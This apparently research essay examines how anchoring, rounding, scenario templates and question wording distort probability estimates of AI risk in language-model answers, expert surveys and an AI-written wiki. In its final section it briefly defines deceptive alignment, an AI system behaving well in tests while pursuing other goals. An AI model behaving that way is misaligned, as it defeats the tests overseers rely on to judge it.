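Models can also give inconsistent probabilities when asked related questions in separate conversations. Jhang asked models about short character sketches and compared the probability they gave a combination, such as "drives a truck and belongs to a birdwatching club", with the one they gave its less likely half. The combination can't be more probable, but in separate conversations Qwen3-8B rated it 13 points higher on average, and gpt-oss-120b about 10 points higher. GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 did not make this mistake on average. When the related statements appeared in the same prompt, the average error disappeared in every model. If a weaker model is asked about one detailed AI scenario at a time, the detail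 will therefore probably inflate its estimates, much as it did for the forecasters Tversky and Kahneman questioned in 1982.

### Round numbers and probability words

Even without a sample figure, a model may use only a few of the values on the percentage scale. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models a number between 0 and 100 and asked for a word or short phrase that described it as a probability. They then asked in a new query what number the phrase stood for. Over 150 trials, each model returned only 8 to 23 distinct numbers, and GPT-5.4 returned nine. Part of this coarseness comes from converting the numbers to words and back, so the result doesn't directly show how many values a model would use in a forecast.

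The returned numbers differed from the originals by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, the best of the 19 models, and 28 points for Llama3-8B. A model that always answered 50 would have been off by an average of 25 points. GPT-5.4's average error was only 5 points, so a model can be consistent while using very few values.

Rounding can produce default probabilities without any template. Suppose a model rounds to the nearest 25% and must give three scenarios positive probabilities that total 100%. One scenario must then get 50% and the others 25% each, so a model that considers the middle scenario most likely can only write 25/50/25. If any scenario can be the most likely, rounding to the nearest 10% allows 36 possible tables, and rounding to the nearest 5% allows 171. Matching probabilities on a few AI-written pages are therefore weaker evidence of a copied example when the model rounds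 coarsely.

Rounding is most harmful for rare events. Petridis and colleagues asked for whole-number percentages, as is common on forms, so the smallest risk above zero that could be reported was 1%.

Expressing probabilities in words adds another source of error. Petridis and colleagues compared the numbers the models gave for 11 probability expressions with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with them closely on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave higher numbers than people for most of the others, including "unlikely" and "improbable". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged 51% among the models and 37% among people. When a model describes an AI disaster as "unlikely", a reader may therefore infer a lower probability than the model would give for that word.

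Letting models explain their answers usually made each model more consistent but did not bring its answers closer to people's. It sometimes introduced new errors. For example, GPT-5.4 nano occasionally reversed the scale, and in one trial it gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

Changing the scale does not easily fix the problem either. In another of Jhang's follow-up tests, 31% of the answers on a scale from 0 to 100 included a percentage that also appeared in the problem. On unfamiliar scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, the share fell below 2%, but the average error rose by about 7 points. An editor who checks AI-written pages only for repeated figures could mistake such a change for an improvement.

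### Warnings in the prompt

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested two warnings that a style guide could give a model, one about anchoring and one about round numbers. They were among 38 prompts tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, using 100 yes/no questions about events that the models could not have seen in training. The warning about anchoring changed the Brier score by 0.001, and the one about round numbers made it worse by 0.011. Neither difference was statistically significant.

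The warning about anchoring moved the models' answers closer to 50%. Their average distance from 50% was 11.9 percentage points, compared with 13.4 for the plain question, and was smaller than with any other prompt. The models seem to have responded with general caution, but moving towards 50% is the wrong direction for a rare catastrophe.

Only two prompts had a significant effect in the main analysis, and both made the forecasts worse. One told the models to use Bayesian reasoning, and the other had them propose, evaluate and select an answer. In a simpler analysis, having the models first consider how often similar events had happened improved the forecasts slightly. This approach is hard to apply to AI catastrophes, which have no comparable history.

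These results are limited evidence about templates because the questions contained no planted anchor, so the warning had no particular number to counteract. The models were also weak forecasters, with average Brier scores between 0.21 and 0.23, only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by answering 50% every time. Newer models may respond differently. Lou and Sun's test is more relevant because their prompts contained a misleading hint, and an instruction to ignore it was also not enough.

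### Testing the template itself

None of these experiments varied the number of scenarios or the sample weights, the two features that matter most in a scenario template. Owusu and colleagues checked whether the number of answer options affected their results, but those options were candidate values for a factual quantity. Schoenegger and colleagues found that a few-shot prompt had no significant effect on accuracy, but they compared it with a prompt without examples, not with one whose examples contained different numbers.

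An organisation that drafts risk pages with a language model could run the missing experiment by giving the model the same evidence many times, each time in a new conversation. Some prompts would include a sample table with weights of 25/50/25, some would use 10/80/10, and some would leave the cells blank. Another set would split the pessimistic row in two. Sample size is less of an obstacle than with human analysts, because collecting 93 answers from a model takes minutes.

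Repeating one question many times would only show how the template affects that question, so the organisation would need files on a range of risks. It should also change the evidence while keeping the template fixed, because a model that always wrote 20/60/20 would appear unaffected by the template even though it was ignoring the evidence.

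## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute has shown how much a survey's format can change people's estimates of the risk of human extinction. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent five months forecasting threats such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100.

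The institute then tried a different question format on the same group. Respondents first read ten example probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Risk by 2100 | Asked in percent | Asked in odds, after examples | First answer ÷ second |
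|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 5% chance of human extinction means 400 million expected deaths, and a 1 in 15 million chance means about 530. These figures differ by a factor of 750,000, while the anchors in Brewer and colleagues' survey changed the doctors' average estimate by a factor of 2.3.

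The two forms differ in more than one way, so nobody can tell which difference mattered. The examples may have reminded people how rare some events are, or worked as very low anchors. The odds format may also have had an effect. People often see percentages in contexts such as elections, where most values lie between 5% and 95%, and long odds in contexts such as lotteries. Separating the effect of the examples from that of the format would take four groups of respondents: percentages with and without the examples, and odds with and without them.

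Neither the experts nor the superforecasters answered the odds version. An institute employee, giving a personal view, expected it to affect them less, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) also suggests that expertise and quantitative training may protect AI researchers, though it accepts that a similar effect might apply to them. Even a much weaker effect would matter. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median probability of 3% for AI-caused extinction by 2100. If the odds version lowered that by a factor of 100 instead of 600,000, it would become 0.03%.

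### Numbers in the background material

Before they answered, the tournament's participants saw background material on AI that listed seven earlier forecasts and surveys, with figures of 5%, 1 in 10, 5%, 5%, "0 to 10%", 0.05% and 5%. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, later suspected that many others had taken the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 10 as the pessimists' position and hadn't wanted to go above it.

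The experts and superforecasters saw the same list. The experts' median of 3% was close to the most common figure on it, but the superforecasters' median was 0.38%, about one-thirteenth of that figure. The superforecasters' individual estimates also varied widely, with the highest about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

The experts' answers and the listed estimates may also have had a common source. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Several of the listed estimates came from the same circles. Experts who already shared those views would have answered near 5% without seeing the list.

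The payment rules could have strengthened an anchor. Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to reward the forecaster, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers. A figure that everyone has read is a natural guess for what others will answer. But in both groups, the people who predicted others best tended to give lower risk estimates themselves, so the reward doesn't seem to have raised their estimates towards 5%.

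### The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios

The institute also had people predict one another's answers in the three-scenario question of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The experts' averages of 28% for slow progress by 2030, 49% for moderate and 23% for rapid diverge from a 25/50/25 template by only about 0.004 bits. But a panel can reach such an average without a single member giving an answer like it. Suppose it has three camps (the figures are invented):

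| Camp | Share of the panel | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 25% | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Middle | 50% | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| Enthusiasts | 25% | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Average | | 27.5% | 48.75% | 23.75% |

The average is within one point of the real panel's in every column. The sceptics' high figures for slow progress balance the enthusiasts' high figures for rapid progress, and the largest camp keeps the moderate scenario's average the highest. Averaging tends to level out forecasts in this way because confident forecasts for different outcomes offset each other.

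In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the middle half of forecasts for rapid progress ran from 10% to 30%, so the experts can't all have copied the same figure. Across the questions that let forecasters express uncertainty, the paper attributes 51% of the variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty. However, quartiles don't show how many people answered exactly 25%. A chart of the individual answers could show this, since copying or an untouched default would produce a spike at one set of values.

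The institute reported averages for this question because averages add up to 100%, while medians may not. It reported medians for most other questions. The panel's scenario weights are therefore a different kind of summary from most of its other forecasts, and only the averages have the levelling tendency.

The scenarios' names and contents raise a separate problem, because two respondents could choose "slow" while expecting very different futures. The white paper first described the slow scenario as a plateau near current capabilities. Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, considered it very ambitious, because it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. In December 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was mid-2032. One of the survey's researchers replied to Bouchard that some panellists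 thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

### A share of votes is not a probability

The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But the survey had asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, so the answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. The two can differ widely. For example, an election forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

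The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that readers and respondents could easily confuse. Suppose someone believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. They also think that the panel could misjudge what happened, and is more likely to choose "rapid" by mistake than to miss it. With the error rates in titotal's examples, this person's best answers would be:

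| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | 35% |

The last answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores the question by squared error, and 35% minimises the expected squared error. It is an average of the large share the person expects if progress is rapid and the small share they expect if it isn't. If the institute scored by absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%, the share they expect in the more likely case.

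Working backwards from a vote share requires knowing how reliable the respondent thinks the panel is. Simplify the choice to rapid or not rapid, let a be the share expected to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and let b be the share expected to choose it otherwise. Someone who gives rapid progress a probability of p should then answer:

expected share = b + (a − b) × p

If the panel never errs, an answer of 23% means p is 23%. If a is 90% and b is 10%, the same answer means p is about 16%. If a is 86% and b is 20%, it means p is about 5%.

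This equation has the same form as the linear model of partition dependence, with a − b in place of w. Even a respondent who reasons without error or bias will therefore give answers that vary less than their beliefs do. Some of the resemblance between the panel's averages and a template could come from the question itself.

The respondents may not have answered the question as written. It ran to three and a half pages, including the scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, said afterwards that he had misread it. If some people gave probabilities and others gave vote shares, the 23% is an average of two different quantities.

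After discussions with titotal, the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". Its researchers defended the design, saying that they wanted a question they could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress was, and that they trust the panel's collective judgement more than any individual's. They added that the criticism had no large effect on the results because the report had several pieces of evidence for each of its five main findings. These are fair points, but the 28/49/23 split is still a forecast of vote shares, so it is wrong to use those figures as scenario weights in a sum of risks. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding separate questions about the panel that the institute can score.

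### How the panel's answers moved in 2026

Asking the same survey question again after the world has changed can help separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of the question's form. In its first wave, the panel estimated where AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a preset scale, on which electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". The panel answered the same question again about nine months later, in April and May 2026. The experts' average probability that AI would be at least a technology of the century rose from 63% to 70%.

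The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also tracked people who answered both times. On the scale, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the general public's only from 7.18 to 7.25. All three groups saw the same scale twice, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain the larger shifts. The experts and superforecasters were probably responding to news about AI. Still, 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

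Experts in the same wave answered a clearer version of the question about the panel's opinion. They gave the probability that more than half of the panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. The median probability was 80%, and the median year was 2050. The answer still mixes a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, but it is at least a probability, and a majority verdict depends less on a few stubborn panellists than an exact vote share does.

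### Forecasts within a scenario

Researchers can ask forecasters what would happen if a scenario came true without asking how likely it is. In a 2026 survey of economists, released through the National Bureau of Economic Research, Ezra Karger and colleagues asked for economic forecasts both overall and within scenarios. The respondents disagreed about the long run mainly because they expected different economic effects from highly capable AI. Someone who gives rapid progress a 2% chance can still have a well-founded opinion about those effects, and replacing that 2% with a template's 25% would not change that opinion.

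The expert panel answered similar questions about catastrophe in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) counts an event as a catastrophe if more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median experts' forecasts were:

| Outcome | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
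| AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts seem to have considered each outcome separately rather than applying a uniform rule. In their answers, rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe over the century by five, but cybercrime losses by only about 1.5.

The conditional forecasts also limit how much poor weights can distort the total risk. If the risk of catastrophe by 2100 under moderate progress is 5%, an invented figure between the two in the table, weights of 25/50/25 give a total risk of 5.5%. The economists' average weights give 4.5%, and the panel's 28/49/23 would give 5.3% if it were a set of probabilities. The total would stay between 2% and 10% under any weights, but halving all three conditional risks would halve it whatever the weights.

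Conditional answers can have their own biases. People who see "slow" and "rapid" side by side may feel they should give clearly different numbers. Most of the catastrophe forecasts are also familiar round figures, and experts might give much lower ones after reading the odds of rare events, such as being struck by lightning or a newborn becoming president. A world with rapid progress would probably also differ from a slow one in other ways, such as its politics or level of investment, so the fivefold increase isn't purely the effect of speed.

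Analysts can check conditional forecasts against unconditional ones. After the 2022 tournament, a subset of the superforecasters put AI-caused extinction by 2100 at a median of 0.225% overall and 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. If nearly all the risk depends on AGI arriving by then, these medians imply a roughly 23% chance that it will. The experts' medians of 2% and 6% imply about 33%. Medians from separate questions may not be exactly consistent, but a large gap between these implied chances and the groups' stated AGI timelines would suggest that people answered each question without considering the others.

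### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about the long-run effects of advanced AI. Its 2022 survey had 738 respondents and its 2023 survey had 2,778. In one question in each survey, respondents assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among five preset outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median for "extremely bad" was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

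That 5% limits how much the list could have influenced the answer. An even split would give each outcome 20%, so in the linear model, someone whose own estimate of extinction was zero would still report (1 − w) × 20%. A stated 5% therefore means that the weight on the even split was at most 0.25, or less if the person's own estimate was above zero.

The number of outcomes may have mattered more to other respondents. The 2023 survey also asked part of the sample directly for the probability that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The average answer was 16.2% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*), while the average for "extremely bad" on the five-outcome question was 9%. The ignorance prior is 50% for the yes-or-no question and 20% for the five-outcome question. The averages therefore differ by 7.2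 points and the priors by 30, which would put the weight on the question's form at 0.24.

This estimate is very rough, because the direct question names disempowerment and doesn't assume that the machines will exist. The medians also contradict a simple version of the model. An even split should have raised everyone's answer to the direct question, but both medians were 5%. The difference must come mostly from people who gave higher answers, some of whom may have written 50% to mean that they didn't know.

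Another version of the question was about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by humans' inability to control advanced AI. This is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than the outcome itself. Yet 51% of respondents to this version gave it more than a 10% chance, compared with 47% for the general version. Support theory would predict this result, since the wording names a cause. But different people answered the two versions, and with samples of 661 and 1,321, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance.

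The survey's questions about timing show much larger effects. Grace and colleagues asked half the respondents for the probability that machines would outperform people at every task within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. They asked the other half for the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Respondents given the first form put the 50% point 34 years away, while those given the second put it 17 years away. Asking about every occupation instead of every task moved the 50% point even more, from 2047 to 2116. Respondents to the occupation version had first considered particular jobs, including one they thought would be among the last that machines could take over, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases.

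The researchers combined the answers from the two timing forms so that neither alone determined the headline date. Using both forms also allowed a stronger test of whether opinion had changed. The combined forecast in 2022 was 37 years. In 2023, even the form that produced later dates gave a forecast shorter than 37 years, so the change wasn't just due to which form people received.

Not every change in wording had an effect. In a 2023 question on how much society should prioritise safety research, half of the respondents saw an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and their answers didn't differ from the other half's. Respondents also rated how much concern eleven AI-related scenarios deserve, and could add a scenario of their own. Only 115 of 1,345 did. The list may have covered most people's worries, or people may have stopped looking beyond it, as they did with the fault trees.

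### Why the median stays at 5%

Researchers and journalists often quote the 5% median. Its stability over seven years could reflect a settled opinion, but it could also reflect respondents' preference for round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave them at least 10%. About a fifth therefore gave an answer from 5% up to just under 10%, and most of them probably wrote exactly 5%. The median falls inside this group and would stay at 5% until about 8% of all respondents moved from the group to a lower figure.

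The median answer was the same in 2022 and 2023, but the average fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The 2022 median would have doubled from 5% to 10% if another 3% of the sample had answered 10% instead of 5%. When answers cluster on a few round values, the share of respondents at or above each value is more informative than the median.

Answers can cluster even if respondents didn't copy a number, because people who feel that a risk is small but serious may write 5% as the smallest percentage they use comfortably. The anonymised answers are public, so others can count how many people chose 1%, 5% and 10%, and check whether those who had thought most about AI risk used a finer scale. On average, those people gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability than other respondents did. They should have given a lower one if experience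 with rare events reduced estimates as much as the odds version of the question did among the public.

### A survey with seven boxes

A survey at Harvard University in March 2026 adapted the direct question for a general audience. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk based on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and took questions from the physicist Greg Kestin. Before and after the event, attendees chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people, whose median rose from 40–60% to 60–80%. The AI researchers, who had typed in their own numbers, had a median of 5%.

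If respondents had ticked boxes at random, the results from before the event would have been almost the same. Kestin and Soares calculated averages by replacing each range with its midpoint, and the seven midpoints average exactly 50%. Four of the seven boxes, or 57%, are at 40% or higher.

| Summary | Random choice of box | Audience before the event |
|---|---|---|
| Median box | 40–60% | 40–60% |
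| Average | 50.0% | 50.5% |
| Share at 40% or higher | 57% | 57% |

The audience wasn't answering at random. After the event, 61% chose the same box as before, whereas random choices would match only about 14% of the time. Some people may have remembered their first answer, but those who changed it mostly moved up (29 people, compared with 6 who moved down). People who knew little about the subject moved up by 12 points on average. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none moved up and two moved down.

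The boxes could still have raised the estimates. Only one of them lies below 5%, so someone who puts a risk at 1 in 10,000 has to tick the same box as someone who puts it at 4%, and the averages count both as 2.5%. The middle box is labelled "roughly a coin flip", and people who take the middle of a scale as typical would tend to choose it. Kestin and Soares list the boxes among several possible reasons for the gap between the audience and the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title and had been asked to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. Giving half of a similar audience a blank box to fill in would show how much the ranges contribute.

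### What rounding costs

Forecasting tournaments can test whether fine distinctions between probabilities, such as between 63% and "about two thirds", are worth making. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018) by rounding forecasts from the Good Judgment Project to coarser scales and scoring them again. The project had competed in geopolitical forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence community funded. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, and superforecasters lost the most accuracy. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that many people doubt that probabilities apply to unique events, but if these people were right, rounding would not have reduced accuracy.

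Rounding forecasts to a few set values worsens a skilled forecaster's Brier score by a larger percentage than a less skilled forecaster's. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are correct and spread evenly over the scale, and an editor divides the scale into equal bins and replaces each forecast with the middle of its bin. This adds an average penalty of one twelfth of the squared bin width, which is 0.0008 with ten bins and 0.0093 with three. The three-bin penalty makes an average score of 0.20 about 5% worse and an average score of 0.05 about 19% worse.

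An analyst can write any percentage in the three rows of a scenario table, so this kind of rounding comes from habitual weights, not from the format. If analysts use only 25% and 50%, their tables leave out any finer judgements they made. The probability of a rare event can disappear entirely. Rounding to the nearest 5% would turn the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI-caused extinction into zero and the experts' 3% into 5%.

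### Scores on AI progress

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. Four of them concerned how well AI systems would do on tests: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many subjects; QuALITY, questions about long texts; and the International Mathematical Olympiad, at which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

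| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Multiplying the probabilities across the four rows makes the combined results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. This ratio overstates the evidence in the experts' favor because the four outcomes aren't independent. A forecaster who underestimated AI progress in general would have been wrong on all of them.

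AI progress has continued to be faster than forecasters expected. In spring 2026, the panel's median expert expected that by the end of the year the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. By 8 May, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

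The 2022 tournament also covered topics other than AI, and on those, forecasters often overestimated progress rather than underestimating it. Both experts and superforecasters expected green hydrogen to become cheaper than it did, and expected machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than the public.

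However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. A preset number can therefore be better than a considered judgement if the preset comes from data. The formulas had an advantage because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed badly on the AI tests, where scores rose quickly. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend formula.

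These scores don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is the better estimate of extinction risk. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Similarly, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that people who expected AI to match humans by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected it later. Someone can correctly predict that benchmark scores will rise rapidly and still think that benchmarks measure little of what matters.

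The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts put it at 9%.

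## What the numbers in an AI-written compilation show

Readers can look for these effects in a finished work, the Longterm Wiki, which the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute launched in 2025. The institute builds tools for forecasting and estimation. Language models drafted most of the wiki's roughly 550 pages. Copies from January 2026 are titled EA Crux Project, and one from April 2026 is titled Cairn Wiki. Few of the wiki's probabilities come from a named forecaster, so they are poor evidence about AI. They are more useful for studying how such numbers get written, because readers can compare the pages with the instructions used to produce them and compare copies from different months.

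### What the style guides ask for

Longterm Wiki's *Model Style Guide*, in a copy from April 2026, requires each page that analyses a single risk or mechanism, such as competition between AI companies, to contain three to five scenarios with probabilities. The page must also give its subject's share of total AI risk, for which the guide provides a template with the blank "[X-Y%]". The guide lists missing uncertainty ranges as a common fault, to be fixed by adding low, central and high estimates. A writer can add these estimates without learning anything more about the subject.

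Another of the wiki's style guides contains the instruction "Quantify everything possible" and a sample table of four scenarios weighted 15%, 45%, 25% and 15%. Numbers also help a page's rating, since the *Model Style Guide* includes "quantified where possible" in its description of a page that earns four out of five for rigour.

The guide's own examples repeat some figures. One sample table gives the same low, central and high values (10%, 30% and 50%) for both the yearly growth of AI capabilities and the probability of coordination, which are unrelated quantities. Two separate examples also use 5–15% as a share of AI risk. If twenty pages each used that range for a different risk, no single page would look wrong, but the midpoints would add up to 200% of all AI risk.

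The guides also contain sound advice. Longterm Wiki tells writers to consider how often similar events have happened before they model a mechanism. It accepts "highly uncertain" as a valid finding, with a sample range of 10–60%. It also warns that multiplying probabilities assumes independence, and recommends listing the correlations or drawing a diagram of influences instead. Some sample ranges in the wiki's guides are asymmetric around the central value, so a model that imitated every example would not always write symmetric ranges.

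### Five futures that total 132.5%

The wiki's index of AI futures divides the period from 2024 to 2040 into five scenarios. In "aligned AGI", researchers solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Slow takeoff muddle" is gradual progress with mixed results. In "misaligned catastrophe", alignment fails and people lose control. "Multipolar competition" has many rival AI powers, and in "pause and redirect" governments and companies agree to slow down. A 2026 version of the index gives these ranges:

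| Range in the index | Midpoint | Highest value the other four ranges allow |
|---|---|---|
| 15–35% | 25% | 30% |
| 5–25% | 15% | 20% |
| 10–25% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 30–50% | 40% | 45% |
| 25–45% | 35% | 40% |

Four of the five ranges are 20 points wide, and the midpoints add up to 132.5%. The last column assumes that exactly one of the five futures will happen, so the probabilities must total 100%. The lower limits total 85%, which leaves 15 points to distribute, so no future can be more than 15 points above its lower limit. Four of the five upper limits are therefore impossible. The remaining one, 25%, is possible only if every other future is at its lower limit.

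EA Crux Project's *AI Future Projections* (the wiki index as of 7 January 2026) includes the caveats that scenarios can blend, that other futures are possible, and that readers should debate the probabilities rather than take them as facts. Blending could explain a total above 100%. If the midpoints are right and no more than two futures can occur together, the chance of a blend is at least 32.5%. Futures missing from the list would lower the total. When a list allows both overlaps and gaps, no total can be wrong, so readers lose the simplest check for mistakes, which is whether the probabilities add up to 100%.

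The wiki's pages are also inconsistent about which futures can lead to which. The catastrophe page rules out a transition from aligned AGI "by definition", but the aligned AGI page lists misaligned catastrophe among the futures it could degrade into if alignment fails after early successes.

A bias described earlier could produce the same total without any blending. Suppose a language model was asked about each future in a separate yes-or-no question, and every answer drifted towards 50%. In the linear model, five such answers total 132.5% when the weight on the evidence is 0.78. Undoing the drift would lower the catastrophe midpoint from 17.5% to 8.5%, whereas rescaling the five midpoints to total 100% would lower it to 13.2%. Choosing between these corrections requires knowing how the language model produced the numbers.

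The rescaled midpoints differ from an even split of 20% each by only about 0.10 bits. The January index uses the even split itself in a table that scores kinds of work by how useful they would be across the five futures. A note under the table states the assumption of "equal scenario probabilities", although the same page lists its own estimates of those probabilities.

The scores don't follow from that assumption either. The index marks each kind of work as valuable, uncertain or not valuable in each future. Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has the same five marks as policy work. With equal weights the two should get the same score, but interpretability gets 0.8 and policy work 0.75. The page also describes compute governance (control over the chips used to train AI) as valuable in four of the five futures, but its row has only three such marks.

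### The same futures on their own pages

Each future also has its own page, and three of the five pages give a different range from the index. EA Crux Project's *Aligned AGI* (copy from 9 January 2026) gives 10–30%, Longterm Wiki's *Multipolar Competition* (copy from 14 February 2026) gives 20–30%, and the page on pausing gives 5–15%. The pages on the catastrophe and the muddle match the index, at 10–25% and 30–50%.

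The probability ranges on the separate pages are more consistent with each other than those in the index. Their midpoints total 112.5%, and any one of the five upper limits could be correct even if exactly one of the futures must happen. One would expect the index to be more consistent, since someone could compare all five ranges side by side there.

Later versions did not drop the numbers. The multipolar page still had its range in February 2026, and the catastrophe page still had several in April. On 9 January 2026, two of the scenario pages ended with the same four-row form:

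| Row | Aligned AGI | Misaligned catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline estimate | 10–30% | 10–25% |
| Optimists | 30–50% | 1–10% |
| Pessimists | 5–15% | 30–70% |
| Median view | 15–25% | 15–20% |

The rows contain no names of people or surveys, and the date column contains only dashes. On both pages, the "median view" has the same midpoint as the "baseline estimate", 20% on one and 17.5% on the other. The median view adds only a narrower range around that midpoint, although it looks like an independent summary of opinion.

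By April, a column of reasoning had replaced the dashes on the catastrophe page, but all four ranges had not changed. The January page already listed general reasons for a higher or lower probability, so the ranges had some support from the start. But neither version contains a reason for choosing 10% rather than 5% as the lower limit, or 25% rather than 40% as the upper limit.

The stories also follow a common form. All three pages (aligned AGI, catastrophe and multipolar competition) have a timeline with three phases and a list of five branch points, and two of them change phase in the same years, 2028 and 2033. A shared assumption about AI progress could explain the dates, since both of those stories have AI systems at or near the level of AGI by 2028–29. But it doesn't explain why three very different histories each have exactly five branch points.

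The probability of each story could have been estimated from its branch points. In the aligned AGI story, all five must go well, including cooperation between the United States and China and a temporary slowdown in AI progress. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the story would have about a 3% chance. To reach 20%, the middle of the page's range, each would need about a 72% chance. The page gives no probability for any of them, so a reader can't tell whether its author would accept 72%.

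Two pages give the same range, 10–30%, for an outcome and for one of its requirements. In April, the catastrophe page gave it as the chance of solving alignment by 2035. In January, another page gave it as the chance of aligned AGI. Aligned AGI requires both solving alignment and several political successes, so it can't be more likely than solving alignment alone. The ranges are consistent only if the political successes are nearly certain once researchers have solved alignment, or if much of the chance of solving it lies after 2035.

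### Six conditions for a catastrophe

The catastrophe page has the most explicit calculation of the wiki's five futures. Its table lists six conditions, each with a central estimate and a range. "Deceptive alignment" means an AI system behaves well in tests while pursuing other goals, and "racing dynamics" means competition that pushes developers to neglect safety. The January figures come from EA Crux Project's *Misaligned Catastrophe* and the April ones from Longterm Wiki's *Misaligned Catastrophe*. The three rows of products use the same multiplication for both versions.

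| Condition | 9 January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is fundamentally hard | 40% (20–60%) | 45% (25–65%) |
| Nobody can detect deceptive alignment | 35% (15–55%) | 40% (20–60%) |
| Racing dynamics dominate | 55% (35–75%) | 60% (40–80%) |
| People ignore warning signs | 45% (25–65%) | 50% (30–70%) |
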